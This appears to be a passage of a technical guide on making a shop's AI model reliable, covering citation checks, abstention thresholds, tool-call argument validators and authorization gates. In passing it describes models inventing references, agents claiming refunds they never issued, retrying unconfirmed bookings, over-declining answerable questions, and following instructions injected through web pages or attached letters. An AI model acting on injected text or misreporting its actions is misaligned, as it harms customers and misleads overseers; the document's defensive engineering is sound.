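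For the second level, *CiteAudit* (2026) compares five fields: title, authors, web address or identifier, venue and year. It calls a citation fake if any field is inconsistent, so a real paper with a wrong co-author gets the same label as an invented one. A validator would do better to report the two separately, because code can correct the co-author from the record, while an invented source must be removed.

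The shop can avoid most of this by having the model write less, as with the order summary. The model returns only the number of a retrieved passage, and constrained decoding limits it to the numbers of passages in the context. Code then adds the page's title, version and date. If the reply needs a quotation, the model can choose a sentence number and code can copy the sentence. The assistant then can't invent, misdate or misquote a source, so the only remaining check is whether the cited passage supports the claim.

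Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgement, because wording alone can't distinguish support from contradiction. "We refund sale items" and "We do not refund sale items" have almost the same wording but opposite meanings. Goo and colleagues found that, for the scientific claims they tested, supporting and refuting passages shared about the same small proportion of words with the claim.

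If a cited passage fails at this level, another supplied passage may support the claim. Goo and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword search, to look for one. On a dataset where a supporting passage existed, BM25 ranked it first 69% of the time. The detector then checked the claim against the new passage before the system changed the citation. In answers from research agents, most claims that deserved a flag had no support in any supplied passage, so changing the citation could not fix them.

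### How often models invent references

Fabrication is common when a model writes references from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the one missing reference in each of up to 69 biomedical passages. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that searches of four databases didn't find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

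The passages may have been unusually hard, since 50 of the 69 missing references were fabrications in published papers. The models rarely reproduced those fabrications and mostly invented new ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Even for real papers with a working identifier, the author list was right in only 51.7% of references, compared with 97.1% for the journal and 95.8% for the year. Models typically gave the correct first author and made up the others, so a validator that checks only the first author would miss most of these errors.

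Invented references reach courts and journals. Hobbs and Hinson recount that in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fake. Looking up the case names would have exposed all eight. Topaz and colleagues describe a surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Such papers are extreme cases. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references mostly appear a few at a time in otherwise ordinary papers. By August 2025, the share of unmatched references had risen by 0.21 to 1.91 percentage points from its level before LLMs, depending on the archive. They estimate that four archives took in about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December.

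### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking that citations exist is much less useful when a system looks up its sources. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical research questions, almost every citation led to a real record, but a single model judged that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations didn't support their claims. The model read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text of some papers. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a study in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across research agents.

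These figures come from different detectors, so they can't be ranked against each other or against the 3% to 18% that Goo and colleagues measured, but they all show the same weakness. A team whose system generates references without retrieving documents should start with the lookup. The shop's assistant retrieves its documents, so its incorrect citations will mostly be to real pages that don't support the claim, and only the costly fourth level catches those.

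### Support is not truth

A grounding check compares a claim with a document, so it can't detect a mistake in the document itself. If the context contains only last year's policy, the outdated claim that customers have 30 days to return a kettle passes all four levels. The page exists, its details match, the words appear in it and they support the claim. Only the earlier checks on the context can catch the error.

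Goo and colleagues measured the difference between support and correctness by applying their detector to 843 questions from PubMedQA, where the label records whether a study's conclusion is yes or no. The detector's agreement with the labels was almost exactly what chance would produce (Cohen's κ of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). They had expected this because the detector was built to judge support and does not assess whether a conclusion is right.

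The check can also reject a true claim. Telling a customer to unplug the kettle before cleaning it is good advice that shouldn't be blocked, but it might not appear in any shop document. A blanket exception for general knowledge would rely on the model to classify which of its own claims need evidence, and it might also exempt claims about water damage. The shop could instead write a short page of safety advice and add it to the documents the assistant searches, so that the advice has a source.

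A record of past checks helps when the documents themselves contain errors. Hobbs and Hinson's system stores every verdict with the evidence behind it. If the shop's system did the same and included the document version, staff who found an outdated policy could list every answer that had relied on it and write to the customers who received those answers.

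## Abstention rules

An abstention rule specifies when the system should decline to answer, either because it lacks the evidence or because the model is unreliable on that kind of question. For example, if a shop's assistant tells a customer that a kettle's warranty covers water damage when no document settles the question, the shop may have to give away a kettle or deal with a dispute. If the assistant had replied that the warranty terms don't mention water damage, staff would have spent a few minutes handling the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer a model could find, but that a model can still decline when it is uncertain.

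### How likely an answer must be to be right

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering beats declining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff p(1-t)>(1-p)t \iff p>t$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining scores 0, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 9 points corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the assistant should decline. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

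The shop can calculate its confidence threshold from its costs. If a wrong answer costs *c* times what a right one earns, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*). For opening hours, if a right answer saves €1 and a wrong one costs €1, the threshold is 50%. For warranty promises, if a right answer also saves €1 but a wrong one costs €49, it is 98%. Declining may also have a cost, because the customer has to wait or a staff member has to reply. If each declined question costs *d* times what a right answer earns, the threshold falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 9 and *d* = 1, that is 80% instead of 90%.

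### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring keeps models guessing, because developers choose models and training methods by their test scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

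A company can make the same mistake with its own tests if it compares versions of its assistant on accuracy alone. Suppose version A gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 25. Version B never declines, and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. B is more accurate. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining earns 0, A scores 70 − 45 = 25 and B scores 75 − 225 = −150.

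Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or decline. They tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

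Smaller models hardly respond to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter threshold made the models decline slightly fewer questions. A high abstention rate therefore does not show that a model is following the threshold. It is safer to have ordinary code compare a score with the threshold, though the system still needs a source for that score.

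### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The easiest signal to get is the model's stated confidence, which the system obtains by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. In Moon's tests, the models' stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty, so it did little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Token probabilities give a finer score. Moon used P(True), which shows the model its own answer in a fresh chat, asks whether it is correct and reads the probability of each of the two option letters. The score must be calibrated before it can be treated as the chance that the answer is right. In a calibrated system, for example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. To calibrate P(True), code fits a curve to labelled answers, converting each score into the share of answers at that level that were right. At a threshold of 75%, using the raw scores did worse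 than declining to answer every question. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to 100 labelled answers also did worse than declining every question, but one fitted to 200 did better. Using all 2,540 labelled answers brought little further improvement.

Agreement across samples needs no access to probabilities. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system sent the first one, and otherwise it declined. These percentages, calculated from their published scores, cover 4,326 factual questions with no penalty stated in the prompt:

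| Model | Right, alone | Wrong, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong. The check also takes three model calls instead of one, and it misses errors that a model makes consistently.

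A predictor trained on which past questions the model got wrong can trigger abstention before the model writes anything. Some predictors use the model's internal activations, which may work even where its replies are misleading, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Training the answering model to decline is more fragile. Moon trained a model to follow stated thresholds, and at a 75% threshold it answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised that to at least 93%.

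The last signal is a failed evidence check, such as a judgement that the retrieved passages are insufficient or don't support a claim in the reply. *Twin Worlds* (2026) criticizes most abstention methods for ignoring how the supplied evidence affects the answer. Suppose the shop's model learned in training that kettle warranties usually cover water damage. If asked twice whether a kettle's warranty covers it, the model would say yes both times with high confidence, and every signal based on its own certainty would pass the answer, even if the shop's documents didn't support it. A failed evidence check should therefore be enough to stop a policy answer. Where the documents cover the question but are hard to interpret, agreement between repeated answers should serve as a second test.

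### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the threshold moves. To draw one, a tester lets the system answer everything, labels each answer, sorts the answers from highest to lowest score, and counts the errors down the list.

Suppose ten answers, in that order, are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right. The last two columns give the total score when a wrong answer costs 1 point or 9 points:

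| Answers sent | Coverage | Wrong | Risk | Score, cost 1 | Score, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 | −5 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 5 | −3 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 4 | −12 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 4 | −20 |

The shop should send the first seven answers if an error loses 1 point, but only the first four if it loses 9. The curve is jagged because there are only ten answers, so risk falls between five and seven answers even as coverage rises. A useless signal would give a roughly flat curve, because sorting by it would put errors anywhere in the list. To compare two signals fairly, a tester has to measure their risk at the same coverage.

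In Moon's results, raising the threshold on calibrated P(True) lowered both coverage and risk. Averaged over the 12 small models, thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% gave coverage of 46%, 17% and 4%, and risk of 29%, 18% and 11%. Instructing the models to answer or abstain gave coverage of 7% to 9% and risk of 16% to 19%, whatever threshold the prompt stated. Moon found no clear evidence that P(True) selected better answers than the instruction did at equal coverage. Its main advantage was that code could lower the threshold to get more answers when errors did less harm.

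### What a conformal method guarantees

A threshold chosen from a curve may look good by luck. Conformal calibration, the method described earlier for catching unsupported claims, corrects for this by limiting the average error rate on new cases. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies it to whole answers. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes this method as declining to answer when an answer's score is below a threshold λ, with λ calibrated so that the rate of hallucinated answers stays below a chosen limit α.

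In the simplest version, staff label the assistant's answers to *n* past questions. Let *w*(λ) be the number of those questions that would have received a wrong answer at threshold λ. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{w(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Adding 1 to the number of wrong answers counts the next question as if its answer will be wrong. With 199 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, at most nine questions may receive a wrong answer, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%.

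This limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. If the assistant answers only 90 of the 199 questions and gets nine wrong, a customer who receives an answer has a 10% chance of getting a wrong one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that safe deployment depends on the error rate among accepted answers. It tunes its thresholds to target that rate on held-out data but doesn't claim a conformal guarantee. The limit also doesn't ensure that the assistant is useful, since a system that declines every question satisfies it.

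The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the labelled ones, so that any of the 200 could equally well have been the new one. Suppose 90% of the shop's labelled questions are about delivery, with 2% answered wrongly, and 10% are about warranties, with 32% answered wrongly. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If a batch of kettles then starts leaking and warranty questions rise to 40% of the total, the same model and threshold give an error rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 14%. Even before the leak, the 5% was only an average, and the error rate on warranty questions was 32%. The shop could calibrate each category separately if it has enough labelled questions in each.

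Moon found that a calibrated threshold can transfer badly to new questions, though his method carried no conformal guarantee. He fitted the curve for P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, whose questions range from well-known subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if they had declined them all. When he fitted the curve on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, the threshold was only too cautious. A new model version can also make a threshold unreliable, so the shop should recalibrate after every model update.

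### How well models decline without a rule

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. It combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details, unknown answers and answers that had changed since training. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting the facts that came before the final question. A small LLM judged whether each reply counted as an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

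Across 20 models, abstention scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. These reasoning models often invented the missing fact, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A system prompt that described when to decline noticeably improved abstention without causing many more needless refusals.

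Those models are now old, and the reasoning finding comes from two of them, but later tests had similar results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that accept images on 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort lowered abstention across the GPT 5.4 family.

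*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks and measured how often a model both acted when it should and held back when it should. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) did best, and the average was 45.7%. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done but held back on only 43.6% of those it shouldn't have. The models were no more careful when a task would change data than when it would only retrieve information, which is a risk for an assistant that issues refunds.

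The shop can easily test for this by asking about a kettle model that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and reports that their behaviour reliably indicates how they handle rare real ones.

### The case against declining

Abstention can make a poor system look good. An assistant that answers only questions about opening hours might make no errors while customers with broken kettles wait for a person. Declining also moves work onto customers and staff, and much of that work may be unnecessary. When told to answer or abstain at a threshold of 50%, one of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions, though it would have answered about 155 of those 483 correctly.

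The usual reply to the charge that abstention hides poor performance is that reports should always give an error rate together with its coverage. A product that is 2% wrong at 90% coverage is very different from one that is 2% wrong at 15% coverage. I think this answers the charge, provided the report breaks both numbers down by type of question, since an assistant could reach 90% coverage overall while declining nearly every warranty question.

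To reduce the burden as well as report it, the shop has to decide how much losing a right answer matters compared with avoiding a wrong one. In the agreement test above, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones it avoided, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 3 for every 10. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, abstaining is worthwhile for both models before counting the cost of the extra model calls, but if errors are nearly harmless, it isn't worthwhile for either. The shop should also log the reason for each declined question. If the log shows that thirty customers asked about water damage and no page covered it, the shop can write one so that the assistant can answer.

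### Declining, asking and answering in part

*AbstentionBench* counts a flat refusal, a request for details and a partial answer as abstentions, but they suit different situations. Declining to answer is right when neither the documents nor the customer can supply the missing information. For example, the warranty does not mention water damage, so the assistant should tell the customer that and pass the question to a person.

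A clarifying question is better than abstaining when the customer has the missing fact. For example, if a customer asks whether she can still return a kettle, the answer may depend on when she bought it. Choosing between asking and abstaining requires identifying the cause of the uncertainty, and *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models struggled to do this. If a policy depends on a known list of facts, such as purchase date and condition, code can check which are missing instead of relying on the model.

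Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask about an ambiguous instruction. The model scores several possible actions, and the robot keeps those above a calibrated threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. When a customer with two recent orders writes "I want to return it", the assistant could similarly score both orders and ask which one she means if both pass the threshold.

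A partial answer keeps what the evidence supports. Some conformal methods split a reply into claims, score each one and remove those below a calibrated threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) aims to improve these methods. A system can also make a claim less specific, for example by replacing "arrives on Tuesday" with "arrives this week" if the evidence supports only the week.

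Removing a claim can make the rest misleading. If the reply is "You can return sale items. They must be faulty," and the check wrongly removes the second sentence, the customer will think they can return any sale item. The splitting step should keep a rule and its conditions together, and the reply should include a note of anything left out: "The warranty covers faulty parts for two years. It doesn't mention water damage, so I can't tell you whether that's covered."

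## Argument validators for tool calls

A customer ordered two kettles at €49.99 each, and one arrived broken. The assistant rightly decides to refund it and calls `refund(order="10482213", amount=4999)`, but the function expects euros, so the call requests a refund of €4,999. The reply to the customer may still say €49.99, in which case it would pass a grounding check.

An argument validator is code that checks the values in a tool call before the function runs. When a call contains the wrong amount, the assistant may have misread the order record, misunderstood the function's description or made the number up. The wrong amount does harm only if the function receives it, so a single validator covers all of these causes and any that testing missed.

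A wrong value also causes errors in later calls that build on it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on chains of calls in which each call uses the previous result. In six-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when the software supplied correct earlier results, and 18% when the model used its own. Across all the models, none of the 869 calls that followed a mistake matched the correct sequence. The right values depended on numbers hidden from the models, which made recovery practically impossible, so agents in ordinary use may recover more often.

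### How often the values are wrong

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, gave models the correct tool and tested only whether they filled in its arguments correctly. Of the failed calls by seven frontier models, 2.1% broke the schema, and the rest followed the schema but had wrong values. On NESTFUL, a public set of linked calls, Claude Opus 4.7 filled in 33.4% of calls correctly when given no worked examples. A call counted as wrong if any field was wrong.

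The researchers name three sources of difficulty. Some arguments are objects nested inside other objects. Some fields matter only if another field has a certain value. For example, a refund needs a bank account number only if the method is "transfer". Other values come from an earlier result with dozens of fields, and the model copies the wrong one.

This test supplies the tool, so it can't show whether wrong values or wrong tools cause more failures. Results differ across benchmarks that count both. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), which compares typed and spoken requests, wrong values made up 39.5% of Qwen3-Omni's failures, wrong tools 15.5%, and missing or invalid arguments 14.6%. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that wrong tools and redundant calls were more common than type errors or invented arguments. All 389 errors that Noorain and colleagues saw after a correct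 history were wrong tools, but their test only required copying the arguments.

The function's design matters too. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), one 70-billion-parameter model got 97.5% of calls to single Python functions right, but only 65% of calls to Java ones.

### The refund in cents, layer by layer

A validator can check six things about a call. The table applies them to the kettle refund and to a refund of the delivery charge with the same mistake:

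| Layer | Check | Kettle: 4999 for €49.99 | Delivery: 495 for €4.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and format | The order number has eight digits, and the amount is a positive number | Passes | Passes |
| Range and unit | The amount is at most €3,000 | Fails | Passes |
| Existence | The order is in the database | Passes | Passes |
| Current state | The amount is at most what she paid minus earlier refunds, here €104.93 | Fails | Fails |
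| User's request | The amount equals the price of what she wants refunded | Fails | Fails |
| Origin | Both values come from her messages or the order record | Passes | Passes |

The first layer is ordinary schema validation. The second layer can detect a wrong unit only when the amount is implausible, because the number 4999 doesn't include a unit. The shop can't set the ceiling much lower, since it once issued a correct refund of €2,400. Renaming the argument to `amount_in_euros` takes very little work and may prevent some of these errors.

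If the shop numbers its orders consecutively, an existence check misses most errors in the last digit, because the wrong number almost always belongs to another real order. Adding a check digit, as on payment cards, lets code catch any single wrong digit.

The current-state check catches a hundredfold error whenever the correct refund is more than 1% of the balance, which is €1.05 on this order. If the customer had asked for a €1 price adjustment and the assistant had passed 100, only a comparison with her request would have stopped it.

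Comparing a call with the request is the hardest of these checks to automate because the customer wrote in free text. The shop could show her the items on the order and let her tick the broken one, so that the code can compare the call with an exact choice. The model then no longer needs to supply an amount. The function can take an order number and an item, and code can look up the price and convert the units. The model could still pass the wrong item, so the code still needs to check the item against her choice.

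### Where each value came from

The origin check passes the kettle refund because the assistant copied 4999 from a trusted record in the shop's database, which stores prices in cents. Checking origins helps catch values that the model guessed or took from an attacker's text. An order number that appears neither in the customer's messages nor in a search of her orders is a guess, even if the order exists.

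Different arguments in the same tool call can require different sources. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A rule that treats the call as a whole has to either block a legitimate email or allow the page to determine the recipient.

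Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and a minimum level of trust. It ranks trusted constants highest, then the user's words, tool results and external text. When the agent combines values, the result gets the lowest trust level among them:

$$\tau(\text{result})=\min(\tau(v_1),\tau(v_2))$$

The call goes ahead only if every argument meets its minimum and breaks no other rule for its role. With perfect labels, PACT blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task in small diagnostic tests. But on 20 real tools, automatic labelling identified only 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. In a larger test with automatic labels, PACT stopped all attacks on the three strongest models, but agents using those models completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks.

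*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows when origin rules stop agents from completing harmless tasks. Its system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. A banking agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop within the margin of error. On office-messaging tasks, success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because agents there often have to contact people or open links they found by reading. The rule blocked these actions along with injected links, which also come from something the agent read. The shop's refunds resemble the banking tasks, since customers usually name the order, or code can find it.

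An origin check can fail if it matches values too loosely. In one test, the user asked the agent to delete file 11. The system refused, but it then let the agent delete file 1 because "1" appeared in the request as a list number. The shop should match order numbers only against other order numbers, so that the 2 in "2 kettles" can't be used to approve a refund on record 2.

Some values, such as a summary of the damage, have no record to check against. For these, a possible signal is the simple classifier that Yu, Sun and colleagues used to predict whether a value would be correct, based on the model's internal activations just before it wrote the value. The classifier's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for token probabilities. But it requires access to the model's internals, and it worked less well outside the dataset, model and sampling temperature used to train it.

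### Preconditions and ordering rules

A tool call can have correct values and still come too early. A precondition is a fact that must hold before a function runs. An ordering rule is a precondition about earlier calls, such as "check eligibility before refunding". *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of an agent that cancels an order before checking whether the order qualifies.

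For the shop, a useful rule would require a positive eligibility result that is newer than the last change to the order and covers the same order and item as the refund. Without the matching requirement, the assistant could check one order and refund another.

The wording of a rule affects what happens when information is missing. "Block the refund if the order is ineligible" lets the refund through when nobody has checked eligibility, whereas "Block the refund until the order is eligible" stops it. Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer the "until" wording for confirmations and permissions.

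They also limit each customer confirmation to one attempt to change data. In one airline test, a customer agreed to a booking, the first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again without telling her. The system blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred her to a person. The rule prevents an agent from gradually changing what the customer agreed to, but here it probably delayed her when asking her to confirm again would have been enough.

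Rules can also block each other. If the refund function requires a return label and the label function requires an approved refund, neither can run. Checking each rule alone won't reveal this, so before deploying the rules, the shop should test a few complete refunds with all of them active.

### Error messages the assistant can use

A specific error message helps after a rejected tool call, as it does after a schema error. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested this with five Qwen models and a system that checks each call against rules about the current state and earlier calls. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the system and none with it. When the system returned the broken rule and a hint instead of a bare refusal, the agents repeated fewer blocked calls, and four of the five models completed more tasks.

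A poorly worded error message can cause the next error. If the validator returns "amount must not exceed 104.93", the assistant may submit 104.93 and refund the whole order for one broken kettle. That amount would pass every layer except the comparison with the request. A better message is "The function takes euros, and the order record stores cents. Look up the price of the item the customer selected." Naik and colleagues allow two retries before their system blocks the call and alerts a person.

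*LEANGUARD* can also search for a nearby valid call without using the model. The shop could safely use this to remove spaces from an order number. Dividing a suspicious amount by 100 would be riskier, because 4999 might be wrong for some other reason.

### Compiling a written policy into checks

The shop already has a returns policy, and writing a check for each sentence by hand is slow. Yu, Kim and Choi automate most of the work in four steps:

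1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. An LLM turns each clause into candidate rules. It chooses conditions from a fixed list that people have written, such as "the order is not delivered", and names the functions each rule covers. It does this five times.
3. Code looks for rules that can't work and repairs or rejects them. It then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. Code saves each rule next to the sentence it came from.

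No model runs when the finished rules check a call, and a decision takes microseconds.

The third step was essential. The LLM turned "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every function until the user had logged in, including the two functions that identify users. Other rules depended on an argument that the function didn't have. Such defects affected 36.7% of the candidate rules from an airline's policy and 13.2% of those from a retailer's. When the researchers turned off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work.

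A rule can also be enforced exactly as written and still be wrong. The compiler turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. The shop could test any new rule on a month of past refunds before turning it on.

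They tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and used a separate handwritten set of rules to count violations:

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, checks | Retail, no checks | Retail, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

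Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. The retail result is more useful for the shop because the retail agent made almost as many changes as before, while the airline agent made only a third as many. In many of the retail violations, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one confirmation may cover a whole batch of changes, the retail figures become 13.6% and 5.3%.

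Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had missed. One of these clauses governs where refunds go, so without a rule for it, an agent could send a refund to the wrong card. To find such gaps, a person has to compare the policy with the list of rules and mark every policy sentence that has no corresponding rule.

The compiled rules also blocked some permitted requests. The airline doesn't let customers change basic economy flights but does let them upgrade the cabin, and one rule blocked both. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so the violation count couldn't show it. The shop could easily repeat this error by compiling "returns within 14 days" into a rule that also rejects a kettle that arrived broken.

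The study comes from a company that hasn't released its software, although the company published the rules and used public benchmarks. The study also describes related systems that generate and test code, or use formal proofs. Those methods offer more assurance that the code meets its specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification matches the policy.

### Calls that never happen

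A validator runs only when the agent makes a tool call. If the agent writes "I've refunded your kettle" but never calls the refund function, no argument check runs. An ordering rule would detect a skipped eligibility check when the refund call arrived, but if the refund itself were skipped, no later call would trigger the rule.

Models omit tool calls often enough that omissions need their own check. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), missing calls made up between 52% and 92% of tool-selection errors for nine open models. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has a separate category for skipped tools.

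Naik and colleagues include a "tool coverage check", in which a model looks for skipped calls. Their system runs this check before each tool call, so an agent that makes no calls never triggers it. A completeness check also has to run before the agent sends its reply or ends the conversation.

The shop can do much of this with ordinary code. When a customer asks for a refund, the software opens a case that can close only with a successful refund, a recorded refusal or a transfer to staff. Code confirms the refund by filling in a template with the payment system's result, and the assistant is instructed not to write its own confirmation. Any case still open at the end of the day goes to a person.

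The case should list each item separately. If both kettles arrived broken and the assistant refunds only one, the call still has the right order number, a permitted amount and a valid eligibility result. Only the second kettle's entry, still open in the case, shows that the shop owes the customer another €49.99.

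## Authorization gates

The assistant refunds order 10482231, which belongs to another customer. It may have swapped two digits of 10482213 or followed an instruction in a letter attached to the chat. The shop could add "refund only the customer's own orders" to the system prompt, but Coralogix's Ariel Assaraf argues in the Help Net Security interview that a system prompt can describe a boundary without enforcing it. He advises companies to assume that an agent able to cross a boundary will eventually do so.

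Enforcement needs a component between the model and its tools. An authorization gate is ordinary code that decides whether this user, through this agent, may take this action on this target. It differs from an argument validator, which checks whether the values are correct. For example, a refund for a broken kettle can have the right amount but be on an order that belongs to someone other than the user.

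### One refund request, step by step

Suppose the customer has logged in and the assistant proposes `refund(order="10482231", item="kettle")`.

1. The proposal goes to the gate. The assistant has no key for the payment system, so it can't issue the refund itself.
2. The gate collects the facts. It reads the customer's identity from the login session, the action and target from the proposal, and the order's owner and refund history from the database. It also looks up the class of data involved, here payment data, because stricter rules may apply to it.
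3. The gate applies the policy and allows the call, denies it, or escalates it to a person.
4. If the policy allows the call, the gate uses its own credential to issue the refund and returns the result to the model. If the policy denies the call, the gate returns the reason.
5. The gate logs the facts, the rule and the decision.

The facts an authorization gate checks have to come from places the model can't write to. If the assistant supplied the customer's identity as an argument, injected text could change it along with the order number.

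The gate has to identify the customer as well as the agent. The same assistant serves every customer, so its identity doesn't show whose orders it may refund. *aiAuthZ* (2026) verifies the human sender of every message, and reports that this blocked impersonation attempts that a policy on actions alone missed.

In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) also hide identifying details from the model. The model works with stand-ins, and the gate translates an approved proposal into the real target. The shop could list the customer's orders as A and B, so the assistant would have no way to name anyone else's order. He and Yu report that, on their own benchmark, the policy in their prototype for cloud servers blocked 93% of unsafe proposals, and a check that each proposal matched its stated justification and context rejected the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

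### A policy that stops the refund

The gate reads these rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies:

```
refund(order, item):
    deny      unless a customer is logged in
    deny      unless that customer owns the order
    deny      unless the item has passed the eligibility check
    deny      if the item has already been refunded
    escalate  if the item's price is over €200
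    allow
any function not listed:
    deny
```

For order 10482231, the gate stops at the second rule. The result is the same whether the model misread a digit, followed a hidden instruction in a letter or believed a customer who claimed to be the owner's husband. The message to the model should be that the order isn't on this customer's account, and it should not name the owner.

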